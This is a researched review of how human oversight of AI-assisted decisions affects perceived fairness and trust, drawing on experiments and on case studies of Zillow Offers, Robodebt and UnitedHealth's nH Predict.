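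People rated full human analysis 0.56 points higher than a computer deciding alone. Giving an official the final say and an occasional look at a case accounts for 0.20 of this gap. Having the official analyse every case accounts for the other 0.36, so by this rough estimate, the analysis itself provides nearly two-thirds of the benefit. All the differences were small, though, and people rated even the fully automated procedure above the middle of the scale.

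Participants preferred full human analysis partly because they thought it more accurate, whereas belief in accuracy did not explain the bank customers' behaviour. This difference may arise because participants could expect the officials to analyse each case thoroughly. But expected accuracy did not explain why people disliked leaving the decision to a computer, so they also seem to value human involvement for other reasons.

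People sometimes prefer less human involvement in decisions made with AI. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. The systems varied in their mix of officials and AI, and in features such as cost, accuracy and the right to appeal. People generally preferred more human involvement for visas, and for parking permits when officials had little discretion. When officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people preferred less human involvement. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* explains that citizens worry about human bias as well as the fairness of AI.

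Human involvement affected people's acceptance of the procedure more than their view of its fairness. Horvath and colleagues had also expected it to make people more forgiving of systems that were expensive or made many errors, but found little evidence of this. Cost and accuracy mattered more than human involvement did. People may have cared so much about cost partly because taxpayers benefit when a permit office saves money, whereas customers who lose a bank branch may see none of the money the bank saves by closing it.

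Studies that compare people with algorithms have produced mixed results. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review studies in which people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, and another in which students thought an algorithm fairer than a university admissions committee. In a study by Nagtegaal, public employees considered human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions fairer for simple ones. If this holds in companies, employees would tend to want people to decide on closures but object less to software that schedules deliveries.

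### Oversight compared with explanations and appeals

A company that tells people about human oversight often explains its decision and offers an appeal at the same time, which makes it hard to know what they are reacting to. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated these measures. They told 267 people that a bank had rejected a loan application from someone called Kim, and randomly varied four features of the case:

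- Some participants saw how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result, while others saw only which information the bank had used.
- The decision was either fully automated, or a bank employee checked it whenever the system had low confidence in its answer.
- Kim could not contest the decision, could object and send more information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide afresh.
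- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and the right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both impressions were associated with higher ratings of overall fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the purpose of the loan mattered. There were even signs that oversight made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias, which fits the British worry about officials with wide discretion.

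Oversight may still be worthwhile, even though Yurrita and colleagues found no effect. They chose the number of participants to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed one as small as those in the study of officials. The employee also checked only doubtful cases, and people might have given more credit to somebody who read every application. The researchers cite an earlier study in which none of the designs for appeals improved perceived fairness. Even in their own experiment, people tended to think Kim had little voice in the process or influence over the result when an appeal was available.

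Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a rejected home loan. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors behind the decision and how much each one counted, while only ten mentioned the use of AI. The customers of branch A might likewise care less about whether software produced the ranking than about how much weight it gave to profit. A director who questioned that weight would be raising the customers' concern, but they could give the bank credit for this only if they heard about it.

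### Trust without examination

A person's involvement can make people more comfortable with AI, so a company may be tempted to put a person's name on a decision that nobody examined, and it may get some of the same benefit. The savings bank's customers knew that a banker had worked with the AI but did not see how. They could have been given much the same description of a banker who approved every AI recommendation without reading it.

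Whether such trust harms anyone depends on the quality of the advice. Suppose customers follow yes-or-no advice in 20 more decisions because it carries a banker's name, whether the advice is right or wrong. If 70% of it is right, 14 decisions change from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong, a net gain of 8. If only 40% is right, 8 improve and 12 get worse, a net loss of 4. Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop can encourage such over-reliance when the service is poor. Customers can't protect themselves by looking for a person's name, because it appears on both good and bad advice.

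In the experiment on officials, participants who read that the official usually relied on the computer judged the procedure less fair than those who read that the official analysed every case. A company that usually relies on the computer but lets people believe its managers analyse every case therefore gains perceived fairness it hasn't earned, and saves the cost of the analysis. Some companies would do this without meaning to deceive anyone, like the British employers who wrongly believed that their hiring managers were making the decisions.

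However, participants considered the mostly nominal procedure about as fair as one in which an official worked without a computer, and fairer than one without an official. This is hard to reconcile with the common claim, which implies that people should think poorly of a decision-maker who usually accepts the AI's analysis. Participants may have valued the official's power to step in, even if it was seldom used. They also knew about the arrangement from the start, and it had not harmed anyone. People who were promised a careful review and later learned that nobody had done one would have an extra reason to feel cheated.

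Human involvement doesn't always reassure people. Neither the hired overseer in the American surveys nor the employee who checked doubtful loans did so measurably. Both were strangers checking an institution's decision about someone else, whereas the bank's customers were getting advice about their own money while visiting their branch. If that difference matters, nominal involvement may be most persuasive when it comes from someone people already know and deal with. Workers might be reassured to hear their own plant manager say "we looked at this carefully", even if the manager had only received the final ranking that morning.

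### Telling people that AI was involved

A company could also avoid suspicion by not mentioning the AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that disclosing AI use reduces trust in the person who used it. Yang and colleagues describe similar findings about consumers, who tend to value a product less when they know generative AI helped create it.

In the savings bank experiment, one group of customers did not know that the banker had used AI. Customers who did know followed the advice 5.4 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Disclosure may have made customers less likely to follow the advice, but the groups were too small to confirm this, and the result is compatible with anything from a drop of nearly 13 points to a rise of about 2.

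These results are consistent with each other if people compare what they hear with what they expected. Someone who assumed a banker did all the work may be disappointed to learn about the AI, while someone who expected only an AI may be glad to hear about the banker. Most employees probably still assume that a board decides on closures by itself. If so, they may be disappointed when a company announces that it used AI, however carefully its directors examined the output.

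This gives companies a reason to keep quiet, but the people affected can't ask who chose the weight on profit if they don't know that a formula exists. Since explanations made the loan decision seem fairer, a company might offset some of the negative effect of disclosure by explaining what the AI did and which choices people made. The bank could say that software estimated how many customers would leave and that the board decided how much local need should count. None of these experiments tested such a combined message.

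### Whether staff would follow an AI strategist

Employees have to carry out a strategy as well as judge it, so their reaction can affect whether it succeeds. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a company in which a strategist recommends a course of action and a manager decides whether to follow it. The strategist can be a person or an AI. If the manager follows the recommendation with probability ρ, then

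chance of the right decision = ρ × s + (1 − ρ) × m

where s is the chance that the strategist is right and m the chance that the manager is.

Gans assumes that AI is better at decisions with plenty of data and people are better at those that depend on judgement, and that managers are more willing to follow AI on the first kind and people on the second. The paper illustrates this with two decisions, improving a supply chain and entering a new market. Putting the paper's example values into the formula gives the last column of the table.

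| Decision and strategist | Manager follows (ρ) | Strategist right (s) | Manager right (m) | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, AI | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.885 |
| Supply chain, person | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.765 |
| New market, AI | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| New market, person | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In the market example, the AI does worse partly because managers usually ignore it. Even if it were as accurate as the human strategist, the chance of a right decision would rise only to 0.68. The company could order managers to follow the AI, which would raise the chance to 0.70 with the original figures. Gans concludes that formal authority helps an AI strategist most where people don't believe it, and that the AI needs little authority where its record is already convincing. Another option is to have people interpret the AI's analysis for their colleagues,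 which could increase ρ even if they added nothing to the analysis.

That last option would improve the decision when the AI is more accurate than the managers and worsen it when the AI is less accurate. The banker had the same effect on customers, but here it occurs inside the company. A respected executive who presents an AI's plan can win support for it without having tested any of its assumptions.

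All these numbers are invented, and Gans calls the paper a thought experiment based on a caricature of what AI can do. Some evidence casts doubt on its assumptions. Gemini outperformed experienced investors at ranking new Kickstarter projects, a task that seems to need judgement, and about a third of managers in the Charter survey said they trusted AI more than themselves. The values of ρ are the most uncertain part, because they depend on how much a particular company's staff trust its AI. The model also covers only employees who have a decision to make. It doesn't address whether a cashier at branch A would consider the closure legitimate, because the closure can go ahead without the cashier's agreement.

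### From loan applicants to whole towns

Nearly all of these experiments concern decisions about individuals, which have simple outcomes, such as whether an applicant gets a loan. A strategic decision can affect different groups in opposite ways. Closing one branch, for example, is bad for its staff and good for the staff of another branch. If outcomes influence people as strongly as they did in the American surveys, the two groups would disagree about how legitimate the same procedure was, and the average of their ratings would not reflect either group's view.

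Stakeholders may also be less willing to accept the use of AI in strategic decisions because those decisions are important. Respondents were less willing to accept a program's decisions on hiring and insurance than on music, and a closure can matter as much to a worker as a rejected job application. In the loan experiment, however, whether Kim wanted a house or a holiday made no detectable difference. None of the researchers varied the number of people affected, so it would be risky to assume that legitimacy keeps falling as that number rises.

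The right to appeal had some of the best results, but it helps little once a branch has closed. The closest equivalent is to hear objections before the board votes, when the bank can still change the weight on profit or drop the closure. Involving employees early seemed to work at High Park, although they were helping to design a system they would go on using.

The participants also knew more about the procedure than stakeholders usually do, and very little about the people behind it. Participants who read in a vignette that an official always analyses the case have little reason to doubt it. Workers at a plant learn of its closure from a press release, a union representative and each other, and they interpret the news based on how management has treated them before. The same statement about careful human review could reassure workers at one company and anger workers at another.

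Closures are unpopular even when no AI is involved. If 80% of a town objects to an AI-supported closure, that figure alone does not show how many would have accepted it from a board that worked without AI or questioned the AI more closely. To find out, researchers could describe the same closure to groups of people in similar towns and change only what the board did with the software's ranking. The directors could approve the ranking without reading it in one version, debate the weight it gave to profit in another, and ask the town about that weight before voting in a third.

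## Three cases in which reliance on an automated system was followed by harm or loss

Researchers can change what participants read about a decision, but they can't close a plant or lose hundreds of millions of dollars to see what happens, so evidence about such consequences has to come from real failures. This section covers three: the attempt by the American property company Zillow to buy and resell homes, the Australian welfare program known as Robodebt, and the American insurer UnitedHealth's use of the nH Predict tool.

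A failure supports the common claim only if the people in charge accepted a system's output without examining it, if examination would have revealed the problem, and if stakeholders withdrew trust because of the blind reliance and not just because of the harm. None of the three cases clearly meets all of these conditions. Only the Zillow case involves a company making a strategic decision about its own business. Robodebt and nH Predict involve many decisions about individuals, although the choice to adopt each system affected whole groups at once.

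### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, best known for its property website, began buying homes through a business called Zillow Offers, on which it staked its future growth. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), in The Wall Street Journal, describes how an algorithm predicted what a home would be worth in a few months. Zillow then offered the owner cash, after allowing for repairs and a small profit.

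The plan assumed that Zillow could forecast prices three to six months ahead with little error. According to WRAL TechWire, the company told shareholders that it had aimed to keep its average result per home within two percentage points of breaking even.

It also assumed that homeowners would know little that the algorithm had not accounted for. According to Mind Matters (2021), this was the fundamental problem, because owners know about the odd layout or the noisy neighbours. Suppose the algorithm values two similar houses at $300,000 each, but one is really worth $285,000 and the other $315,000. Its estimates are right on average, but the owner of the better house refuses the offer and the owner of the worse one accepts, so Zillow pays $15,000 too much for the only house it gets. Some owners will accept less than their home is worth for a quick sale, which reduces the problem but does not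 remove it.

Zillow used pricing specialists, and occasionally estate agents, to help resolve discrepancies in valuations, according to The Real Deal (2021), a property magazine. That doesn't establish whether a specialist could stop an offer they thought was too high.

There is also evidence that Zillow's managers overrode the algorithm in pursuit of growth. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that Zillow planned to catch up with its larger rival Opendoor by offering well above the market value estimated by both its algorithm and its analysts. Staff called the plan "Project Ketchup". If this account is right, some of the overpayment came from the executives' decision. Zillow bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,036 in the third quarter, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow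 Offers Program*.

In October 2021 Zillow stopped buying homes and blamed a shortage of labour. In early November it announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth. It also decided to cut a quarter of its roughly 8,000 staff, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports. The losses fell on shareholders and employees, while many people who sold to Zillow got a good price.

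#### Bad luck or bad judgement

Zillow largely blamed bad luck. It told shareholders that it had faced a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then prices that rose at an unprecedented rate. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data firm Zonda, told Builder that "COVID broke our models".

The behaviour of Zillow's rivals suggests that luck is only part of the explanation. Opendoor and Offerpad faced the same market but began to buy fewer homes during the summer because they were wary of predicting it, according to Bisnow. Zillow more than doubled its purchases.

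Second, Zillow's forecasts had already been wrong earlier in the year, but in a way that made the company money. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes a shareholder letter in which the company expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter, a swing of about 12 percentage points from the second quarter. This implies that it made roughly 5% to 7% per home in the second quarter, far outside the planned range of two points either way. The error was a warning that Zillow could not forecast prices as well as it had assumed, but managers have little reason to investigate an error that makes money. Fortune (2021) suggests that the company may have been lulled into thinking the boom would continue.

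An executive who took the warning seriously could have asked what would happen if the forecasts were wrong by five points in the other direction. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. A 5% loss at that price would have been $20,000 per home, or about $194 million on the 9,680 homes bought in the third quarter. On 3,800 homes, it would have been $76 million. Asking the question would probably have persuaded a cautious board to buy more slowly, even though it would not have made the forecasts more accurate. Buying more slowly might also have cost Zillow a large profit if prices had kept rising.

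It's hard to say how much trust Zillow lost. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the risk of getting prices wrong was greater than he had anticipated. Tom White, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told The Real Deal, "They clearly screwed up," but recommended buying the shares. His response shows that someone can blame managers for a failure and still support the company, but one analyst's rating is weak evidence of what investors in general thought, and no evidence of how the employees who lost their jobs felt.

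### Robodebt

Robodebt was a program that the Australian government used to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. It used simple income averaging, not machine learning. The program took a person's income for a period, often a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, the government could treat the difference as evidence of a debt.

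The method assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight. This matters because entitlement to benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose a student works for the first half of the tax year, then stops and claims benefits:

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
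| Receives benefits | No | Yes |

The student correctly reports no income in the second half of the year. Averaging the correct annual total across the year gives the wrong figure for every fortnight, which makes it look as though the student hid A$13,000.

The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation that the assumption was unlikely to hold for people who didn't work standard full-time hours. It was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He found that averaging was completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

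#### Warnings that did not stop the program

Unlike in the Zillow case, many people with formal powers examined the method. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting the use of income averaging. The program still continued until 2019. A tribunal decision could cancel one person's debt but left the government free to use the same method on everyone else.

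The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, devoted a section of its report to the checks that might have ended the program but did not or could not. These included government lawyers, the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. The report was damning about the last two, according to the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

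The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The average was about A$4,300 per person, and these people had been poor enough to qualify for benefits. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, as Australia's financial regulator recounts in its summary of the inquiry (APRA, 2024). Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation. These actions suggest how seriously the government came to regard the failure, but they do not measure how much trust Australians lost in the government.

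#### Why blind reliance is a poor explanation

The Royal Commission had far better evidence than outsiders have about most companies. It held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

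Because the program was illegal, careful human approval could not have made it legitimate. An official who understood averaging perfectly and checked every calculation before sending a debt notice would still have acted without legal authority. Human involvement could have helped only by changing or stopping the program.

Pressure to save money also explains more of what happened than trust in a machine does. The commission found remarkably little interest in ensuring that the program was legal, and criticised how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings. A separate sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. This suggests that the commission did not see the whole affair as an innocent mistake, though a referral isn't proof of wrongdoing.

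An official with the authority to stop Robodebt could have tested its central assumption by taking a few hundred people whose payslips were available and calculating each debt from both their real and their averaged income. This is much easier than testing a strategic forecast, because the correct answers already existed. The test would almost certainly have shown that the method produced false debts. Whether the official would then have ended the program is less certain, since tribunal decisions pointing to the same problem did not end it. Robodebt is therefore better evidence that questioning needs authority behind it than that nobody questioned the program.

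### nH Predict

Many older Americans get Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, through private plans known as Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth is one of the largest providers of these plans. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, for example during a stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation after a fracture. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long such a stay will last by comparing the patient with similar past patients. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, says the tool draws on a database of about six million people.

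An estimate like this assumes that the new patient will recover about as fast as the earlier ones did. Using it to decide how long a patient should stay also assumes that the earlier patients left at the right time. If their insurers had sent some of them home too soon, the tool would reproduce those decisions, much as software that predicted health spending reproduced unequal access to care.

#### What the plaintiffs allege

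In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), they allege that the company used AI in place of medical professionals to override doctors' judgements and wrongly deny care, although it knew that the tool had a 90% error rate.

One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The company accepts that Lokken's representatives appealed and that it did not cover his later care, but it denies most of the other allegations.

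According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If these reports are accurate, the company treated a forecast as an instruction, and employees had a personal reason not to question it.

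#### What the company answers

UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that it has never used nH Predict to deny care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool. The company says the tool helps families and staff prepare for a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home.

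The company also says that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for care. Even if so, nH Predict may affect the result, because a review on day 17 instead of day 25 creates an earlier opportunity to end coverage. A doctor makes the final decision, so the effect could be harmless if the doctor examines the patient's records properly. Whether doctors do so is one of the facts in dispute.

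#### What the courts have decided

No court has decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims.

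In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over many internal documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers documents about the tool's design goals, the savings the company expected from acquiring naviHealth, and the work of an internal board that reviewed the company's use of AI. The company did not have to disclose the tool's data or source code. The court said it was not deciding whether the company used the tool to make coverage decisions.

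The case began three years ago but is still at an early stage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denied liability and argued that the families should not be allowed to sue on behalf of other members. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission to sue on those members' behalf, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Both dates may change, because the court has since asked the parties to propose extensions.

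The contract claim is unusual because it treats human involvement as part of what the customer bought. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid too much for a plan that promised human review. If a court accepts this, nominal human involvement could breach the contract even when a patient's care would have ended on the same day anyway. Few companies make such promises about strategic decisions, but one that told a union its directors would personally review every proposed closure might face a similar argument.

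#### The 90% figure

Potter explains that the most widely repeated number in the case, nine out of ten, is the share of challenged denials that were eventually reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The number therefore does not mean that nine out of ten of all decisions were wrong.

Suppose the company issued 100,000 denials. At these rates, 200 patients appealed and 180 won. Nobody tested the other 99,800 denials, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate of the error rate for all denials. But many of these patients were old and ill, and some with strong cases may have been unable to appeal.

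According to Potter, when Medicare Advantage plans refused requests for advance approval in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Because high reversal rates are common among these plans, a similar rate for nH Predict is not enough to show that the tool caused the errors.

UnitedHealth could learn much more by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. With 400 cases, they could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. The result would be good evidence in the company's favour if it is right about its process. If the plaintiffs are right, someone with authority could have prevented much of the harm by ordering such a check in 2020.

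#### Cost pressure

A US Senate investigation gives reason to suspect a deliberate effort to save money. According to testimony submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, and that its denial rate for nursing homes increased ninefold. American Hospital Association (2024) reports that the investigators had examined whether insurers were "intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits". Prior authorization means that the insurer must approve treatment in advance.

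The increase came after UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, but the company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time in 2019, so the figures don't isolate the tool's effect. CVS, which Potter does not list among the insurers that used nH Predict, also refused this kind of care about three times as often as care in general. Insurers have a financial reason to shorten expensive stays with or without AI. UnitedHealth replies that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that reviewing whether care is necessary is a normal way to do so.

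If executives wanted shorter stays and chose a tool that would produce them, they understood the assumption and liked its effect, so they were not relying on the tool blindly. Asking them to question its output would then achieve little, since they would be content with the answer. Someone whose duty was to the patients would have to question it.

Political support for the insurer has weakened. In July 2026 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana after government inspectors published new reports about refusals of care, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. In December UnitedHealthcare promised to change its coverage rules less often and pay doctors faster. *UnitedHealthcare pledges fewer coverage changes, faster doctor payments in 2027* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes this as an effort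 to improve the company's often acrimonious relations with clinicians. The tension has many causes, and the promises do not mention nH Predict, so it would be wrong to attribute the tension to the tool.

### The limits of learning from known failures

Collections of failures cannot show how often blind reliance on automated systems leads to harm. People hear about a system when it ruins a business or ends up in court, but rarely hear about a company that accepted a good recommendation without examining it and did well.

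Suppose 1,000 companies each use AI to make a strategic decision. Of these, 900 accept its advice without examining it, 100 examine it carefully, and 5% of the decisions in each group fail. That makes 45 failures among the companies that relied on the AI blindly and 5 among the others. A journalist who investigates all 50 failures will find blind reliance in 90% of them, even though it did not affect the failure rate. To see that, the journalist would also need to know about the 855 companies that relied on the AI blindly and did not fail.

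The harm from questioning a system's advice is even harder to see. If a board rejects sound advice to enter a market, nobody holds an inquiry to calculate the profit it would have made. If Zillow's directors had stopped buying homes in 2019, they would have avoided the later losses, but critics might have accused them of abandoning a promising business because they didn't trust an algorithm.

Hindsight also distorts how people judge ignored warnings. After a disaster, investigators look for warnings that managers ignored, and they often find some because somebody objects to most large projects. A successful project may have had just as many critics, but nobody has a reason to search its e-mails for them. An ignored warning is therefore weak evidence of negligence unless it was specific and came from someone well placed to know. The tribunal decisions on Robodebt meet both conditions, since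 they identified the exact fault and came from a body whose job was to find it.

Selection also affected which errors came to light in two of the cases, so those errors are a poor guide to how accurate the systems were overall. Homeowners decided which of Zillow's estimates became purchases, and they were more likely to accept the ones that were too high. Patients and their families decided which denials anyone would check.

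Failures are still useful for finding out how harm can happen, and comparing the organisation that failed with similar ones can reveal more. Opendoor and Offerpad are useful comparisons for Zillow because they bought homes in the same market at the same time. But comparing three companies can't rule out the effects of other differences between them, such as how much money each had to spend.

Better evidence would require companies to record, before anyone knows the outcome, how closely managers examined an AI's advice. They would then have to compare all the decisions, including the ones that went well. A single company makes too few strategic decisions for this, so many companies would have to pool their records, and companies with something to hide would have the least reason to take part.

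## Whom stakeholders blame and what restores trust

Suppose a year after the bank closes branch A, a newspaper reports that elderly customers have been keeping their savings at home and that burglars have robbed several of them. For the robberies to damage trust in the bank, people have to hear about them and connect them with the closure. They then judge whether the bank could have foreseen and prevented the harm, and revise their opinion of it, perhaps deciding that its managers are incompetent, indifferent or dishonest. The process can stop at any point. For example, a customer who blames only the burglars may think no worse of the bank.

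The psychologist Malle and colleagues proposed a path model of blame, in which people ask whether someone caused the harm and whether they meant to. If the harm was unintentional, blame depends on whether that person had an obligation to prevent it and was able to.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested this model with 199 Americans who acted as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI. They compared pairs of parties that a juror thought had both contributed to the harm unintentionally. In 84% of pairs, the party with more of the two features, obligation and ability, received at least as much of the fault as the other, compared with about 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. The same jurors judged the features and divided the fault, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

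The model gives the common claim some support. A director who approved the closure without examining it had a duty to do so and could have asked why branch A had so few visitors. But under the model, asking questions may also increase blame. A director who asks, learns that elderly customers will keep cash at home and closes the branch anyway has knowingly accepted that risk. The town may blame this director more than one who never found out. Questioning is therefore most likely to protect trust if it changes the decision or produces a reason the town can accept.

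### When an algorithm makes the mistake

Several experiments have found that people react less angrily to harm caused by an algorithm than to the same harm caused by a person. This suggests that relying on AI is not especially damaging to trust.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its selection process gave them low ratings. Some were told that a self-learning algorithm had rated the applicants, others that a human resources specialist had. In the main test of 770 participants, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference.

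Outrage at a company matters more for trust in its management than outrage at what the company did. In another study, Bigman and colleagues measured participants' outrage at the company before and after they learned of the discrimination.

| Who rated applicants | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |
| Specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

The discrimination increased outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, but people already disliked the use of an algorithm, so the company ended up with no statistically significant advantage. When other participants compared two discriminating companies, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 compared with 60). They also gave a company less credit for gender equality if an algorithm had produced it.

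Participants' outrage depended on who had made the algorithm. They were as outraged as they were at a human specialist if its programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, but much less so if the company was known for equality. A workforce that already suspects management of wanting to get rid of older staff may likewise see an AI-supported closure as management's own doing.

The people harmed may also be less forgiving than onlookers. In a British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, while the difference among women was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The finding about motives isn't settled either. A conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an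 algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing.

### When customers stop being lenient

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) examines how consumers react to a brand after a mistake. In one experiment, an electronics retailer had offended people with a fund-raising campaign that referred to a "Chinese virus". Participants could donate up to $1.50 of their pay through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents when an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents when managers had.

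Srinivasan and Abi attribute this leniency to people seeing an algorithm as less able to intend and act, and so less responsible. They then looked for conditions that would remove the leniency. The table shows average attitudes to the brand after a mistake, where higher numbers are more favourable.

| Mistake | By an algorithm | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Investment losses, unnamed program | 4.25 | 3.63 |
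| Investment losses, program called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter, machine learning | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions, test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Clothes chosen without the customer | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Clothes chosen with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

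The leniency disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, learned from data or interacted with customers. When it judged applicants' personalities, people thought worse of the university than if its employees had made the same mistake. Srinivasan and Abi argue that each of these conditions makes the algorithm seem more human. That could explain why people would judge its mistake like a person's, but not why they would judge it more harshly. Participants may have thought that the university should never have let an algorithm judge courage and kindness.

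All the conditions that removed or reversed the leniency can apply at once when companies use AI for strategy. The language models they use in 2026 learn from data, hold conversations and often have names, and a choice between profit and local need involves values. But Bigman and colleagues' algorithm also learned by itself, and people were still less outraged at its actions, so machine learning alone does not always remove the leniency. Both sets of experiments count against the idea that a mistake by AI is always more damaging than a mistake by a person. They don't establish whether questioning an algorithm would have preserved trust, because neither compared managers who had questioned one with managers who had not.

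### When a person shares the decision

When an AI-supported decision causes harm, stakeholders can blame the person, the AI or the company. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants about mistakes in bank lending, such as discrimination against applicants. In the cases described, a bank employee had worked with either an AI system or another employee, and participants were not told which of the two had caused the mistake.

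Participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI system rather than a person, by between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they imagined being the employee, seemingly because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies. A director who says "the AI recommended it" may therefore get less sympathy than one who says "my colleague recommended it".

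People can still blame the AI more than the person who used it. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants rated an AI system's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and its user's at 45. They also thought the AI was better placed to foresee the outcome. This does not contradict the lending studies, because they compared an employee who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. A user may also have less of a duty to catch an AI's mistakes than a bank employee whose job is to assess loans.

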